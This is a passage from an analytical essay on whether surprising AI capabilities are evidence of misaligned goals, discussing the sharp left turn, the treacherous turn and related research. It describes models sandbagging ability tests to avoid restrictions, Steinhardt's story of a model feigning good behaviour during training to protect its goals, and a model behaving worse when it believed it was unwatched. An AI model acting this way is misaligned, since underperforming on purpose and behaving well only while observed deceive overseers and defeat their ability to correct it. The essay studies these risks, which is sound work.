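The last row matters most because the surprise there is direct evidence about goals. The 2026 report describes experiments in which models did worse than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. If a model did this outside the laboratory, its developers would later be surprised by an ability it had been hiding. They would be just as surprised if their tests had simply been poor, so after a capability surprise, developers should find out why they missed the ability. The explanation may reveal more about the system's goals than the ability does.

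The main objection to this line of reasoning is that people can understand a system's goals without being able to predict its abilities. People who write a chess program know that its goal is to win, because they wrote that goal themselves, but they can still badly misjudge how well it will play. Much of the surprise at Mythos Preview was that its skills came some months early, and a forecast can be off by months without anyone having misunderstood the model's goals. The objection is weaker for trained systems than for chess programs, because the same training produces both the abilities and the goals. Still, the behaviours on Amodei's list are better evidence of unforeseen goals than any number of unforeseen skills.

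### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares proposed a stronger connection in a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI's skills will at some point start to carry over to fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not. He drew on the evolution analogy, in which human minds became able to send people to the moon without people becoming correspondingly devoted to passing on their genes.

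In the same year, Yudkowsky gave a reason for the difference. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, so experience tends to correct it. But nothing in the world corrects a goal merely because it differs from ours. If this is right, many kinds of training will produce general skill, but developers will have to instill good goals and preserve them.

This premise would come closer than the others to completing the argument. If it held, a large, sudden spread of ability into new fields would be a warning about the system's goals, because it would take the system outside the situations in which those goals had produced good behaviour. But the surprise alone does not establish the premise, which is a claim about how goals generalize and needs its own evidence.

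Amodei is more hopeful about that. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that explains the values it wants them to have, so that they can apply those values to cases nobody listed. He writes that training a model's character in this way is "surprisingly powerful and generalizes well", though nobody can be sure it will hold up in new situations. He also has a commercial interest in the method working. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model even though its hacking skills had improved sharply, which gives his view some support. But that improvement was far smaller than the jump Soares has in mind, and the tests could cover only situations that people were able to set up.

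Yudkowsky's asymmetry also has a difficulty, because developers try to correct a system's goals even though nature does not, and they can keep trying as the system becomes more capable. The asymmetry becomes dangerous if these corrections stop working, either because developers can no longer tell good behaviour from bad or because the system resists. In 2022 Steinhardt noted that larger models had so far become less brittle in unfamiliar situations, although he could see why the trend might reverse. Since nobody has yet observed a leap of the size Soares describes, confidence in either direction seems premature.

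### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it acts on its real goals. He calls this a "treacherous turn". The AI's goals stay the same throughout his story, although to people watching, it would look as though power had turned a good system bad.

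Steinhardt's 2022 essay on weird failure modes describes a simple version. Suppose developers are training a model to do backflips, but it has a different goal. After each attempt, training adjusts the model towards whatever would have scored better. Training will therefore change the model if it pursues its own goal, but will leave its goals alone if it does perfect backflips. A model that understands this and gives enough weight to the future will do backflips until the developers put it into use, then pursue its original goal. Its behavior can change at that point even if its goals and skills stay the same.

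CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the problem in its textbook with a child who owns a company and needs to hire adults to run it. Saints want to help, sycophants tell the child whatever sounds good, and schemers plan to take the company for themselves. All three behave alike while the child is evaluating them. If the child discovers that a manager is far cleverer than anyone thought, the child learns how much that manager could steal if they were a schemer, but not whether they are one.

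The treacherous turn assumes bad goals and explains why nobody noticed them, so it does not connect surprising abilities to bad goals. Steinhardt at first found the backflip story "pretty crazy and implausible", and he still had several doubts after thinking it through. He could not see why a model would develop a private objective when one that wants what its developers want scores just as well. A goal is usually easier to learn than the skills for pursuing it, so a model may have learned the intended goal well before it can scheme. Few agents, including humans, pursue one fixed quantity above everything else, and detailed stories about the future are nearly always wrong. He thought these points made the exact story unlikely, but they did not reassure him much, because the outcome still depends on which of the well-scoring models training happens to find.

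Some evidence supports a milder version of the pattern. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe nobody was testing it. This shows that a model's conduct can depend on whether it thinks it is being watched, but it doesn't show that the model was waiting for a chance to seize power.

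If a system were waiting for such a chance, a capability surprise would make the chance come sooner. Developers who thought they had another year to check its goals might already have a system strong enough to stop hiding them.
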